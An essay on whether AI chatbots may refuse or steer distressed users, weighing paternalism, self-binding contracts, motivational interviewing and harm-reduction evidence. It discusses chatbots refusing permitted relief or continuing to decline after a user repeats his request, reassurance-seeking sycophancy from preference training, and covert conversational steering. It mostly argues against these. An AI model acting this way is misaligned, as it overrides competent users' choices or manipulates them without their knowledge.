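People usually ask for relief because they feel bad. If strong feeling alone made a request involuntary, almost none of these requests would be voluntary, and soft paternalism would permit nearly as much interference as hard paternalism. Begon raises the same worry about soft paternalism in general, arguing that it can justify stopping people just to check whether they are choosing freely, and banning activities that people often take up without choosing freely. Everyone fails to meet the full conditions for a voluntary choice some of the time, and some people like being impulsive. The threshold for voluntariness can also disguise an existing mistrust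 of certain groups. A chatbot would have this fault if it questioned requests for distraction from users who mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis but not from users who mentioned a bad day at work.

A more defensible test is whether the feeling stops someone from understanding or weighing their choice. The mourner knows what a quiz is and that the funeral happened. Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree, so it also makes sense to examine a choice more closely when more is at stake.

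Even where there is doubt, soft paternalism supports only a limited response. Its defenders allow others to give information or point out a mistake in reasoning, but require them to respect the voluntary choice the person then makes. An AI could therefore ask the tenant a question before the chapter begins, but it would not be justified in refusing him the story every night until he gives in.

Designers may hope that such gentle checks will replace refusals. Grossmann (2026) tested a similar hope in *Paternalism and Deliberation*, using a gambling game. Players could open up to 25 boxes worth $20 each, but one hidden box would wipe out everything they had won. A representative sample of Americans set limits on how many boxes a player could open, and some could also make the player wait a day before deciding. Those who could impose a delay did not set looser limits, even when they imposed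 one, so the delay added to the restrictions instead of replacing them. This game is very different from a conversation with a distressed user, but developers could easily do the same, adding a check-in question while keeping every refusal they already had.

Critics also complain that soft paternalism allows too little intervention, since the tenant remains free to lose his home once he has heard the warning. Dworkin's entry describes a different position, weak paternalism, which permits interference when people choose means that will defeat their own ends. If the tenant wants to keep his flat, a weak paternalist has a reason to intervene even after the warning. The drinker's case is different because he wants numbness and drinking achieves it. Unless the weekend will spoil his other aims, a paternalist could object only by saying that numbness is a mistaken aim.

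### When the tenant changes his mind

Suppose on a calm Sunday last month, the tenant told the chatbot not to start the story on any evening until he had opened one letter, whatever he said at the time. Tonight he writes that he has changed his mind and wants the chapter now. Dworkin's consent condition doesn't settle what the chatbot should do, because the tenant gave his consent and then withdrew it.

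Philosophers call this kind of arrangement a Ulysses contract. In Homer's story, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without being lured to his death, so he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The modern version is a type of psychiatric advance directive, a document people write while well to say how they want doctors to treat them in a future crisis. Some people with bipolar disorder want to authorise treatment they expect to refuse when manic, and Dutch law provides for this.

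There is a good case for siding with the tenant's earlier self. He predicted tonight's message and left instructions for it. A commitment that ends the first time he asks to be let off is useless for his purpose. Holding him to it also doesn't require the chatbot or its developers to judge his willpower, since he already did that himself. If autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values, making a plan and arranging to stick to it is one way to exercise autonomy.

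Derek Parfit imagined a more extreme case, in which a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he makes the document revocable only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise not to give it, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to consent. Parfit thought she might reasonably believe that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists.

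This is hard to say of the tenant, who has changed very little in a month. If he is the same person, it seems he can release the other party from the promise, as anyone who receives a promise ordinarily can. He may also have learned something since that Sunday, perhaps by speaking to his landlord this afternoon or getting terrible news from home. He was calm that Sunday, but that doesn't guarantee he was wise, because it is easy to be strict about dread when one isn't feeling any. Mill's objection to slavery contracts is also a reason to distrust any agreement that a person can never leave.

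The comparison with psychiatry supports both sides. A self-binding directive is meant for a time when illness has impaired the person's ability to decide. The tenant is tired and reluctant, but he understands what he is asking for, so his present wishes deserve more weight than a manic patient's refusal might. But treating someone by force is a grave intrusion, while delaying a chapter is a minor one and needs less justification. The chatbot can't force him to do anything, and he can always close the app.

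The drinker is a better parallel to Ulysses, who told his crew in advance to ignore any later order to untie him. If the drinker asked while sober for help stopping after two drinks, and cancels the request after six, his being drunk is a reason to follow the earlier instruction.

Anderson and colleagues would let the user overrule the AI at any time. That protects the tenant from mistakes he made last month, but a commitment he can cancel with one message does little to bind him. He could instead set the terms for leaving in advance, for example that a cancellation takes effect the next morning, or immediately if his circumstances have changed. Tonight the chatbot could then remind him of what he wrote, ask whether anything has happened, and offer to look at one letter with him. If he still wanted to cancel in the morning, the arrangement would end.

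If the user never set such terms, the case for continuing to decline is much weaker. If the chatbot still declined after he had heard the reminder and repeated his request, it would be choosing between two of his wishes when he is competent to choose for himself.

### What a friend can do that a chatbot can't

A friend could probably refuse the tenant with less offence. Tsai argues that friendship changes what an intervention means, because friends have a shared history and have chosen to show each other their weaknesses. A friend who worries that someone can't cope is often responding to what that person has confided. Friends also interfere in each other's lives over the years, so neither becomes the other's permanent supervisor.

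Tsai rejects the simpler explanation that friends have special standing just because they are better informed. If he is right, a chatbot with a perfect memory of all ninety nights would still lack that standing. The tenant has confided in it, but it has confided nothing in return, and he will never need to intervene for its good.

A chatbot also knows less than a friend, because it sees only what the user types. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues point out in *The Code That Binds Us* that people may treat the same assistant as a secretary at one moment and a confidant at another, so it is hard to tell which standards of behaviour apply. The tenant might welcome a remark about unopened post if they see the assistant as a confidant, but find it baffling if they see it as a story generator.

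Scale makes these mistakes more serious. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. If one in a hundred of them asked for relief from a feeling, and a policy wrongly refused 5% of those, 500,000 people a month would be refused for the same mistaken reason, whereas someone misjudged by a friend may have other friends who judge better.

Quong and Turner disagree about whether acting by a general rule is disrespectful. Quong thinks a friend's paternalism is easier to justify than a state's, because a friend acts on detailed knowledge while a law treats everyone alike. Turner thinks treating everyone alike can be more respectful. A seat-belt law applies to every driver, so no driver has to feel that the government doubts him in particular.

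A chatbot may have the disadvantages of both, because its developers set a general policy without knowing the tenant, but he receives it as a personal comment about his life. The app would be closer to a seat-belt law if it offered every user a break after an hour, whatever they were doing. That reminder would insult nobody, but it would not address most of what makes the tenant's case worrying.

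The company behind the chatbot also has its own interests. Manzini and colleagues stress that a relationship with an AI always includes the developer as a third party. A company that charges for use earns more if the tenant keeps playing, but it may also want to refuse conversations that could bring bad publicity. Neither motive has much to do with what is good for him, and he can't easily tell which one shaped the reply.

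*Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* suggests that people normally protect their autonomy by resisting restrictions, but that AI can be too opaque for them to notice when it restricts them. This is another reason for a chatbot to tell users when it is withholding something.

### Going along is also a choice

Still, going along with a user's stated goal is not neutral. Developers commonly train chatbots by having people compare replies, then making the chatbot more likely to give the kind they prefer. Anderson and colleagues argue that this rewards whatever feels supportive in a single exchange. Their example is a user who keeps asking about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, but raters who see one reply at a time have no reason to mark it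 down.

The chatbot that reassures the checker for the twentieth time may therefore be doing so because strangers preferred soothing answers during its training. Its developers could have trained it differently, so they can't avoid responsibility for the effect on her by saying that they left the decision to her.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar argument about nudges, which influence people's choices without removing any options. A cafeteria has to put the food somewhere, so he concludes that some influence is inevitable. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, replies that the fact that every choice has some setting doesn't mean somebody must design that setting to improve people. People have to live somewhere, for example, but many old towns grew up without a planner.

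Koralus's reply works better for towns than for commercial chatbots, which are planned from the start. But it does expose a gap in the argument from training. Even if no reply is neutral, the user's request is still a reason to go along with it. Developers who train a chatbot to do something else need a stronger reason.

### Proposals from 2026

Several researchers have proposed that developers give chatbots a duty or an aim beyond pleasing the user. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, proposes treating chatbots as fiduciaries. Doctors, lawyers and investment advisers have fiduciary duties because clients depend on expertise they can't check for themselves. Erickson argues that an AI designed to seem like an attentive adviser should meet a similar standard. It would act in good faith for the user's benefit, protect their private information, disclose conflicts of interest and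 avoid prolonging conversations at the expense of their mental health.

Erickson answers the objection that a chatbot is a tool, and tools have no duties, by arguing that the duty can fall on the companies that build and deploy it. He also disagrees that the chatbot would become overbearing, because a fiduciary is an adviser and not a moral authority. The chatbot could refuse to help with self-harm but still answer a question about vaping, perhaps with a warning. He admits that the line is hard to draw, and suggests considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects anyone else.

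The ban on self-dealing is the clearest part of the proposal. A company could not end each of the tenant's chapters on a cliffhanger to keep him paying. But a company with no financial interest would still have to decide whether to play the story, and a duty to act in the tenant's best interests doesn't define them. Erickson himself notes that ideas of a person's best interests vary between cultures.

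Laukkonen and colleagues argue that developers have concentrated on stopping AI from doing harm, which can produce a system that is safe but doesn't help people live well. They propose "positive alignment", in which developers also aim at human flourishing but let people and communities decide what flourishing means. They warn that this could become paternalistic if a system relied on hidden values or pushed users towards a narrow idea of the good life. Their safeguard is the user's consent to being guided.

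Koralus had criticised the idea of asking AI to improve people's wellbeing a year earlier. He argued that helpful steering of individuals, repeated across a society, could become a "soft totalitarianism" that weakens people's ability to find things out for themselves. He would prefer AI that asks good questions, as Socrates did, and leaves the answers to the user. That approach suits the tenant, who could work out for himself what he is afraid of finding. It would be tiresome for the mourner, who asked for a quiz and doesn't want to answer questions about her life.

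Anderson and colleagues offer the most detailed plan, for an optional wellbeing mode. The cheapest training method would score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. A more expensive one would train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out from part of it. The most expensive would follow up with consenting users days or weeks later and favour conversations that left them with less regret or greater clarity. Users would also choose whether the AI should carry out requests, think a problem through with them, or challenge them as a coach would.

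Anderson and colleagues answer several objections. Follow-up data may be unreliable and intrusive, they say, but the measures companies use now, such as engagement, also affect users' lives, and nobody audits them. Adding reminders and settings to an ordinary chatbot would be simpler, but they doubt these changes would last if the chatbot's training still rewarded immediate approval. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users can choose the mode and leave it, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people.

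Letting users choose is a weaker answer for the people who cause the most concern. Someone who has spent three months avoiding his post may well avoid a setting called "coach" too, and the drinker is unlikely to pick it on a Friday night. A company could reach them by making the coaching mode the default. But then many users would receive guidance only because they never opened the settings, and it would be hard to say they had consented.

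## What does motivational interviewing do when someone is not ready to change?

Addiction counsellors have long worked with people who, like the drinker, are unlikely to ask for coaching. Many use motivational interviewing, in which the counsellor draws out a person's own reasons for changing instead of supplying reasons. Trials suggest that it slightly reduces drinking and drug use for a while, about as much as other treatments do. Chatbots can reproduce its techniques fairly well. But a counsellor's client knows that the conversation is about change, whereas the drinker has only asked for company.

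### Wanting and not wanting to change

The psychologist William Miller first described motivational interviewing in 1983 as a way to help people with alcohol problems, and he later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. At the time, many addiction counsellors relied on confrontation. *Effectiveness and User Experience of a Smoking Cessation Chatbot* (He, Basar and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a hard-hitting style meant to break through patients' defences and for decades considered the only way to make them listen. Counsellors sometimes told hesitant patients to come back when they were serious.

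Miller already had some reason to doubt this. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, which he wrote with Gary Rose, describes an earlier trial in which supervisors ranked nine counsellors by how much empathy they showed. The ranking predicted about two thirds of the variation in clients' drinking six months later. Nine counsellors are too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggested that a counsellor's manner might matter a good deal.

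Ambivalence means wanting and not wanting a change at the same time. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), an American government manual, calls it normal and treats resistance as an expression of ambivalence rather than a trait of the client. The drinker may want a rest from his week and also dread Monday, without being in denial about either.

Miller and Rollnick use the term "righting reflex" for a helper's urge to put people right. They think it backfires because an ambivalent person already knows both sides of the argument. If the counsellor argues for drinking less, the client tends to take the other side. *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* gives the underlying hypothesis that what people hear themselves say is especially likely to persuade them.

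The counsellor therefore listens for two kinds of statement. Change talk favours changing, such as "I can't face another Monday like the last one". Sustain talk favours carrying on, such as "It's the only time I relax". The counsellor tries to bring out more change talk, and responds to sustain talk respectfully without arguing. The main skills are:

- Open questions, which invite more than a yes or no
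- Affirmations, which recognise a client's strength or effort
- Reflections, which are either simple (restating what the client said) or complex (adding a connection or meaning the client left unspoken)
- Summaries of what the client has said so far, including any reasons for change
- Asking permission before giving information or advice

### The drinker, answered two ways

Suppose the drinker writes on Saturday afternoon that he has had six beers, feels almost nothing, and wants company until Monday. The chatbot has already asked whether he is thinking of suicide, and he has said no.

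A lecturing chatbot replies, "Six beers is a lot, and alcohol makes low mood worse." He answers that everyone drinks at weekends. The chatbot tells him that people often minimise a problem this way and that he should see a professional, without asking what has kept him from doing so. He writes that he has had a horrible week and has earned the beers. The chatbot may be right on every point, but he has made two arguments for drinking and none against it.

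A chatbot using motivational interviewing could start with an open question: "Sure, I'm around. What happened this week that makes feeling nothing sound good?" The user writes that his boss humiliated him and he doesn't want to think about it until Monday, though Mondays are worse after a weekend like this. The remark about Mondays is change talk, so the chatbot answers with a complex reflection: "Drinking gets you away from him for two days, and then you have to face him while you're feeling ill."

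He agrees, and mentions that he stopped after two drinks at his sister's birthday. The chatbot offers an affirmation: "Stopping at two in the middle of a party takes some resolve." He writes that he'd quite like to feel human this Monday. The chatbot summarizes and asks another open question: "So this is a break from work, you feel worse on Monday, and you've stopped early before. What would you like to do with tonight?" He doesn't know. The chatbot asks permission before giving advice: "I could suggest a couple of things, or we could play a word game. Which would you prefer?" If he picks the game, the chatbot plays it with him.

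This drinker is unusually cooperative. A real one might ignore the first question, and even this one may open another beer.

### An experiment with two counselling styles

In *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993), Miller, Benefield and Tonigan compared a directive, confrontational counselling style with a gentler, client-centred one. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers, 18 women and 24 men, to an immediate two-session check-up in one of the two styles or to a waiting list. Audiotapes confirmed that the counsellors behaved differently in the two styles.

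Overall, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and was still down a year later. Clients resisted more when the counsellor was confrontational, and those who resisted more did worse at one year. The more a counsellor confronted, the more the client was drinking a year later, with a correlation of 0.65.

The correlation between confrontation and drinking is weak evidence that confrontation makes people drink more. Clients were randomly assigned to the two styles, and the styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking. The causation might run the other way, since a counsellor may confront a client more because he drinks heavily or insists he has no problem. Each group also had only about 14 people, and a strong correlation in such a small sample is often partly luck. The evidence that confrontation provokes resistance is stronger, because it comes from comparing the randomly assigned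 groups.

### How much it helps

Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol* summarises a 2023 review of 93 trials with 22,776 people who used alcohol or drugs. The table gives the average advantage of motivational interviewing in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that the reviewers counted as no difference.

| Compared with | Straight after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
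|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.12* |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 | 0.07* | 0.12 | 0.06* |
| Assessment and feedback | No data | 0.09* | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Another active treatment | 0.07* | 0.05* | 0.08* | 0.03* |

Motivational interviewing has a moderate advantage over no treatment at first, but the advantage soon becomes small. The reviewers detected no advantage over other active treatments at any point. They also found no difference in readiness to change, which the method is meant to increase, although few trials measured it. They judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias.

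The results for other behaviours are no more impressive. Frost, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change*, examined 104 reviews on subjects from gambling to dental care. They found moderate-quality evidence of a benefit in 11 of 155 pooled comparisons, but the benefit was small and mostly lasted less than six months. They rated the evidence in another 128 comparisons as low or very low quality.

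Many researchers never checked whether counsellors were practising motivational interviewing, which is part of the problem. The treatment is also short. It was a single session in 30 of Cochrane's trials, and a small reduction in drinking after one conversation may be worth having.

### Whether change talk explains the effect

*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) tested the theory behind the method by combining 36 studies in which coders had counted what counsellors and clients said. Counsellors who used more of the recommended skills heard more change talk, meaning client statements in favour of changing (a correlation of 0.55), but also more sustain talk, meaning statements in favour of staying the same (0.40), perhaps partly because longer sessions contain more of every kind of statement.

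The results fit the theory better when the researchers used proportions instead of counts. A higher share of recommended skills went with a higher share of change talk (0.11), which went with less of the risky behaviour later (0.16). These links are weak, and the second accounts for less than 3% of the variation in outcomes. Taken separately, change talk did not predict outcomes, while sustain talk predicted worse ones (0.19). Counsellors' empathy did not predict outcomes either, despite the striking result from Miller's nine counsellors.

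*Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials* reports a similar result from a trial of counselling for harmful drinking in Goa, India. Less talk against change mattered more than extra talk in favour of it. If this is right, a chatbot may do more good by not provoking a drinker into defending his drinking than by getting him to speak in favour of change. But people who argue against changing may be less likely to change whatever anyone says to them.

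In a New Zealand trial, Sellman and colleagues (2001) tested more directly whether steering helps. Everyone received usual treatment for alcohol dependence, and some also received either motivational interviewing or client-centred counselling without steering. Six months later, the motivational interviewing group had lower rates of heavy drinking, while the group given unsteered counselling did no better than people who had usual treatment alone. This suggests that kind listening was not enough by itself, though it is only one trial.

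### When to steer and when to stay neutral

Counsellors who can steer a client's decision have to decide when to do so. Miller's *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing* distinguishes equanimity, a general quality of good counselling, from equipoise, a deliberate choice to stay neutral about what the client decides. Miller wants counsellors to choose consciously whether to be neutral. Neutrality seems right when someone is deciding whether to adopt a child or donate a kidney, but wrong when someone keeps driving drunk. Counsellors disagree about many of the cases in between.

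A counsellor who wants to stay neutral can use a decisional balance, in which the client gives equal attention to the pros and cons of each option. But this can weaken the commitment of people who have not made up their minds. In a trial with 509 heavy-drinking students (Carey et al., 2006), motivational interviewing alone reduced drinking, but students who also did a decisional balance drank about as much as the control group. The researchers thought the exercise had reminded these students of what they liked about drinking.

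Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) found a similar pattern in four experiments on people's real goals. Considering a goal's good and bad consequences made undecided people less committed to it and people who had already decided more committed. However, two meta-analyses of studies with student drinkers have conflicting results on whether adding a decisional balance makes counselling less effective. In the 2013 edition of their textbook, Miller and Rollnick still advise against using a decisional balance with ambivalent clients when the aim is change.

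If the drinker half wants to cut down, a balanced list of pros and cons could weaken that wish, even though it might look like the fairest answer a chatbot could give. A chatbot could stay neutral while helping the tenant decide whether to keep the flat, because that is a real choice between ways of living. A gentle push to open the letters is easier to defend, because opening them would help him whether or not he kept the flat.

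### Is it manipulation with good manners?

Westra and Aviram describe the method as "client-centered, albeit directive", and *Motivational Interviewing, Motivational Enhancement Therapy (MET), and MET plus CBT*, a description for psychologists, calls it "strategically goal-directed". A counsellor follows up on the client's remark about Monday but not the one about relaxing. The client may leave believing he reached his conclusion unaided, and one could fairly call this a polite form of manipulation.

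Defenders can rightly reply that the counsellor works only with reasons the client already has. If the drinker truly didn't mind his Mondays, the counsellor would have nothing to reflect back to him. But this is a limited defence, because an ambivalent person has reasons on both sides and the same skills could tip him either way. A salesman could draw out a hesitant customer's reasons for buying, and a chatbot company could draw out the tenant's reasons for subscribing for another year.

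As with the tenant whose story was secretly dulled, it matters more whether the person would object if they knew about the steering. Someone who came for help with drinking less presumably wouldn't. A counsellor can also be open about the steering, and a typical line quoted by He and colleagues is "What you choose to do is up to you."

The gentler conversation with the drinker does badly on this test. He asked for company, and the chatbot's first question sounds like small talk but begins an intervention. The chatbot would be more honest if it wrote, "I'd like to ask about the drinking. Tell me to drop it and I will." He might well tell it to drop the subject, but he would at least know what he was refusing.

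### Chatbots as counsellors

Researchers have mostly studied whether chatbots can sound like motivational interviewers. *New Doc on the Block* (Karve, Calpey et al., 2025) found 15 studies of AI systems using the method, most of them on scripted or rule-based systems. Thirteen reported good feasibility or acceptability. Only six checked how faithfully the system followed the method, and only three reported substantial changes in behaviour.

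Language models score well on such checks, at least when they write single replies. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) had three models rewrite an addiction psychiatrist's lines in transcripts of 34 real sessions. When ranked on standard measures of competence, with a penalty for wordiness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 sessions and the psychiatrist in seven. About 96% of the models' reflections were complex, compared with 39% of the psychiatrist's. In a separate test with written practice dialogues, two other psychiatrists could not reliably tell which replies came from a model.

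Jha and colleagues warn that the scoring may favor the models. It gives a psychiatrist no credit for a well-timed "yeah" but always counts a complex reflection. The psychiatrist's typical reply was seven words long, and the models' were between 27 and 46. The clients' lines were also fixed, so no model had to handle a client's reaction to its reply. When another team had GPT-4o hold 45-minute conversations with actors, it averaged about 2.5 to 2.7 on five-point scales where 4 is good. Jha and colleagues suggest that a simpler prompt may explain the lower scores, but live conversation is probably also harder.

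*Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini with therapists over 3,706 replies. An automated measure rated most of the model's replies as suited to the context. Where the two differed most, the therapists tended to clarify something or end the session, while the model offered empathy and kept the conversation going. That habit would not help the tenant, who already finds it hard to stop.

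There is less evidence about what happens to users. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers*, paid 106 smokers to talk to a GPT-4o chatbot, typically for about 19 minutes. A week later, their confidence that they could quit had risen from 2.8 to 4.5 out of 10. Their sense that quitting was important rose by half a point, and their readiness to quit did not change significantly. They gave the chatbot 42 out of 50 for empathy, whereas nurses in an earlier study averaged 46.

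The study had no control group, and the researchers had mostly chosen smokers with low confidence, some of whom would probably have given higher ratings a week later anyway. An automated grader, built on GPT-4o like the chatbot, classified 98% of the chatbot's statements as consistent with motivational interviewing. The grader agreed reasonably well with human coders on ten transcripts. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) cautions that an AI judge's scores can be stable without being valid.

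He and colleagues ran something close to a chatbot version of the 1993 experiment, randomly assigning 229 smokers to a scripted chatbot that used either motivational interviewing or confrontation. Smokers liked the motivational one better, but the researchers found no evidence that it motivated quitting any better. Intentions to quit and confidence rose in both groups. The researchers measured these right after the conversations, so the study doesn't show who later quit.

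Newer models may well do better than the ones in these studies. But a higher fidelity score would not show that users change, since human counsellors who practise the method achieve only small effects.

### Users who did not come for help

Many people in the trials had not come for help either. Cochrane's review includes studies in prisons and army recruitment centres, and Magill and colleagues included students whose universities had sent them to a programme after an alcohol offence. But they presumably knew that the conversation would be about their behaviour. Frost and colleagues list focusing on a problem to change as one of the method's basic processes, along with engaging the client, evoking a desire to change and planning. If the drinker asks for a word game and a chatbot starts drawing out his regrets, it has chosen for him which problem to focus on.

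The method also needs some ambivalence. *Motivational Interviewing in the Treatment of Psychological Problems* (2025) describes it as a way of communicating with people who are considering some action. A drinker who writes "I hate that I do this every weekend" fits that description, but one who is looking forward to his weekend may not. The mourner has nothing she needs to change. The checker may already badly want to stop asking about the stove. If so, she needs help stopping, and questions about why she might want to would waste her time.

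A chatbot also differs from a counsellor in when and how often it talks to someone. A counsellor usually sees a client between one and four times, by appointment, and could see the drinker on Tuesday when he is sober. The chatbot talks to him on Saturday while he is drinking, and he may not remember on Sunday what he resolved. It may also talk to the tenant every night, and a tactful question about the letters that is welcome once or twice would be nagging by the thirtieth night.

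Asking permission probably carries over best to an AI, because a user can refuse in one word and go back to what he wanted. If the drinker refuses and asks instead how to get through the weekend without making himself ill, drawing out his reasons to stop drinking won't answer his question.

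## What does harm reduction say about helping with a risky choice?

Harm reduction services answer questions like the drinker's every day. They help people who use alcohol or other drugs reduce the harm to themselves, whether or not they intend to stop. The evidence is good for needle exchange and more modest for work with drinkers. A chatbot can use the same approach to provide relief within limits, though it suits the drinker better than the tenant, who escapes into a story the chatbot itself tells.

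### Help without conditions

A drop-in centre that admits people who are drunk is practising harm reduction, and so is a nurse who gives clean needles to someone who will inject tonight. Collins and Clifasefi (2026), in *Harm-reduction Approaches for Alcohol Use*, describe the approach as practical and compassionate help that doesn't require people to abstain, or even to drink less. The client chooses the aim, which might be fewer blackouts, seeing family again or quitting alcohol altogether, and any reduction in harm counts as progress.

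Most alcohol treatments reduce harm indirectly, by getting people to drink less. Collins and Clifasefi use "harm reduction" only for help that aims at the harm itself. By their definition, a chatbot practises harm reduction when it gets the drinker to eat dinner and stay off the road, but not when it tries to talk him out of Sunday's beers.

Supporters justify the approach partly by respect for persons, which they take to mean serving the drinker's own aims. In earlier studies by Collins's team, only 5 to 11% of homeless people with alcohol problems wanted to abstain. Washington State University's *Alcohol harm reduction can also reduce other substance use* reports that participants in a later trial ranked meeting basic needs and living better well above quitting. In the University of Washington's *Study shows power of supportive care for alcohol addiction*, Collins goes further and says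 that "people inherently know how to take care of themselves". That seems too strong, since the tenant has not managed to do so for three months.

Supporters also argue that harm reduction gets better results because people who would refuse anything stricter will accept it. If trials showed no benefit, this argument would fail, but the argument from respect for people's choices would still hold. That respect gives less guidance when someone is too drunk to choose, though, and keeping them safe still matters then.

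### Counselling people who keep drinking

Collins, Clifasefi and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 homeless people in Seattle with alcohol use disorder to four counselling sessions or to the usual local services, in *Randomized controlled trial of harm reduction treatment for alcohol (HaRTA)*. In the sessions, counsellor and client tracked whichever measure of drinking the client cared about, set goals the client chose and discussed safer ways to drink. The counsellors used the style of motivational interviewing but didn't press anyone to cut down.

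Three months later, the counselled group averaged 10 drinks on their heaviest recent day, down from 23. The control group went from 22 to 14.5, so much of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Alcohol-related harm and positive urine tests also fell more with counselling. The groups did not clearly differ in quality of life, abstinence, or how many people avoided getting drunk.

A larger trial had weaker results. Collins, Duncan and colleagues (2021), in *Combining behavioral harm-reduction treatment and extended-release naltrexone for people experiencing homelessness*, assigned 308 people to usual services, counselling alone, counselling with injections of naltrexone (a drug that can reduce craving), or counselling with placebo injections. Over 12 weeks, counselling alone beat usual services on two of the five main outcomes, alcohol-related harm and physical quality of life.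 It made no significant difference to how much or how often people drank, or to their mental quality of life. Counselling with naltrexone beat usual services on four outcomes, but did no better than counselling with the placebo. After treatment ended, the treated groups stopped improving, while the usual-services group continued to improve.

In the second trial, harm fell without a clear fall in drinking. This partly supports harm reduction, which is meant to reduce harm even if people don't drink less. But neither trial compared the counselling with treatment that requires abstinence. The team that developed the counselling also ran both trials, and Collins and Clifasefi co-founded a company that develops harm reduction training.

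A broader review, *The effectiveness of abstinence‐based and harm reduction‐based interventions* (O'Leary, Ralphs and colleagues, 2024), found less encouraging results across 34 studies of 15,255 homeless adults. Harm reduction services made almost no difference to substance use compared with usual services, most of which expected abstinence (0.03 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.14). New abstinence-based services lowered use by 0.28 standard deviations, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The reviewers had low confidence in about half of the papers. They also measured substance use rather than harm, so the results don't show whether people who used just as much were safer.

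A chatbot would be trying to reduce harm that is partly emotional, and there is little evidence that harm reduction helps with that kind of harm. *The effectiveness of housing-based interventions and harm reduction among adults experiencing homelessness* (Nieradko-Heluszko, Szpakow and Karakiewicz, 2026) reviewed nine recent controlled studies and found that effects on mental health varied and often weren't significant.

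### Clean needles and measured drinks

Needle exchange has better support, at least against HIV. Palmateer and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions to prevent HIV and hepatitis C*, drew on 27 reviews and 61 studies and found sufficient evidence that needle programmes reduce HIV transmission and risky injecting. For hepatitis C, the evidence was sufficient only for needle programmes combined with prescribed substitutes such as methadone. The European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), in its summary *Needle and syringe programmes to prevent HCV and HIV infection*, cites a 76% lower risk of hepatitis C among people who used needle programmes regularly, but only in European studies. *Effectiveness of needle and syringe Programmes in people who inject drugs* notes that much of this research is low quality. This is presumably in part because few researchers would run a trial that randomly denied some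 people clean needles.

Managed alcohol programmes give measured drinks on a schedule to people with severe alcohol problems and no stable home, often along with housing, meals and medical care. They aim to keep clients from drinking mouthwash or hand sanitiser, and to prevent withdrawal, which can be life-threatening. In *Scoping review of managed alcohol programs*, Smith-Bernardin, Suen and colleagues (2022) found 38 such programmes, mostly in Canada.

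Researchers have not yet tested managed alcohol programmes in randomised trials. *Trajectories of Alcohol Use and Related Harms for Managed Alcohol Program Participants* (2021), the first controlled study to follow clients at several sites, compared 59 clients in six Canadian cities with 116 similar people outside the programmes. According to *Grayken lessons*, a discussion of one client's liver injury, both groups reported drinking about the same total amount, but the clients drank on more days and had fewer drinks on each. The clients also reported fewer harms than the comparison group in the first month and at six months, though the difference later disappeared.

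Collins and Clifasefi also cite *Participation in Canadian Managed Alcohol Programs* (2022), a study of 205 clients and 128 controls, which linked the programmes to fewer hospital stays and a lower risk of death, but people who join a programme may differ from those who don't. *The effectiveness of substance use interventions for homeless and vulnerably housed persons* reports mixed effects on the liver across the studies it reviews, and no long-term comparison of clients' health exists.

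### Does help encourage the behaviour?

Critics often call this kind of help enabling. Collins and colleagues quote a definition of enabling as an act that "may be reasonably thought to reinforce drinking or hinder recovery". The usual example is a spouse who makes excuses for a partner's drunken behaviour. A counsellor who explains safer drinking may seem to do the same, because the client could take the advice as permission to drink.

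Part of this objection is a prediction that people will use more, or take more risks, if someone makes the consequences less severe. The evidence goes against this prediction for people who already use heavily. Counselled drinkers in Seattle did not drink more than the control group during treatment. O'Leary and colleagues' result makes a large average increase in substance use unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. People who use needle exchanges inject more safely, and clients of managed alcohol programmes seem to drink about as much as similar people outside them.

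None of this settles whether such help normalises drinking for everyone else. Someone who would never have started, or who was about to stop, might take the service as a sign that heavy drinking is acceptable. Trials that enrol only people with alcohol use disorder can't detect that effect. It matters more for a chatbot than for a shelter, where most clients may already drink heavily, because a popular chatbot could give millions of people the impression that getting drunk for a weekend is a normal response to a bad boss.

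### Is the helper complicit?

Someone could accept all this evidence and still think helping is wrong because anyone who knowingly assists a harmful act shares responsibility for it, even if the help makes the act safer. Trials can't refute that claim because they only measure outcomes.

A defender of needle exchange can reply that the client would have injected anyway, and that the nurse only made the injection clean. This reply works less well for managed alcohol programs, where staff pour the drink. Staff have to argue that the client would otherwise have drunk something worse or gone into dangerous withdrawal.

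A defender of helping can also argue that there is no wrong for the helper to be complicit in. A man who spends a weekend drunk and alone may be unwise, but he wrongs nobody else. If he is supposed to be looking after his children, he does wrong them, and a chatbot that keeps him entertained while he drinks is harder to defend. A helper who walks away from someone in danger may also be partly to blame for what follows.

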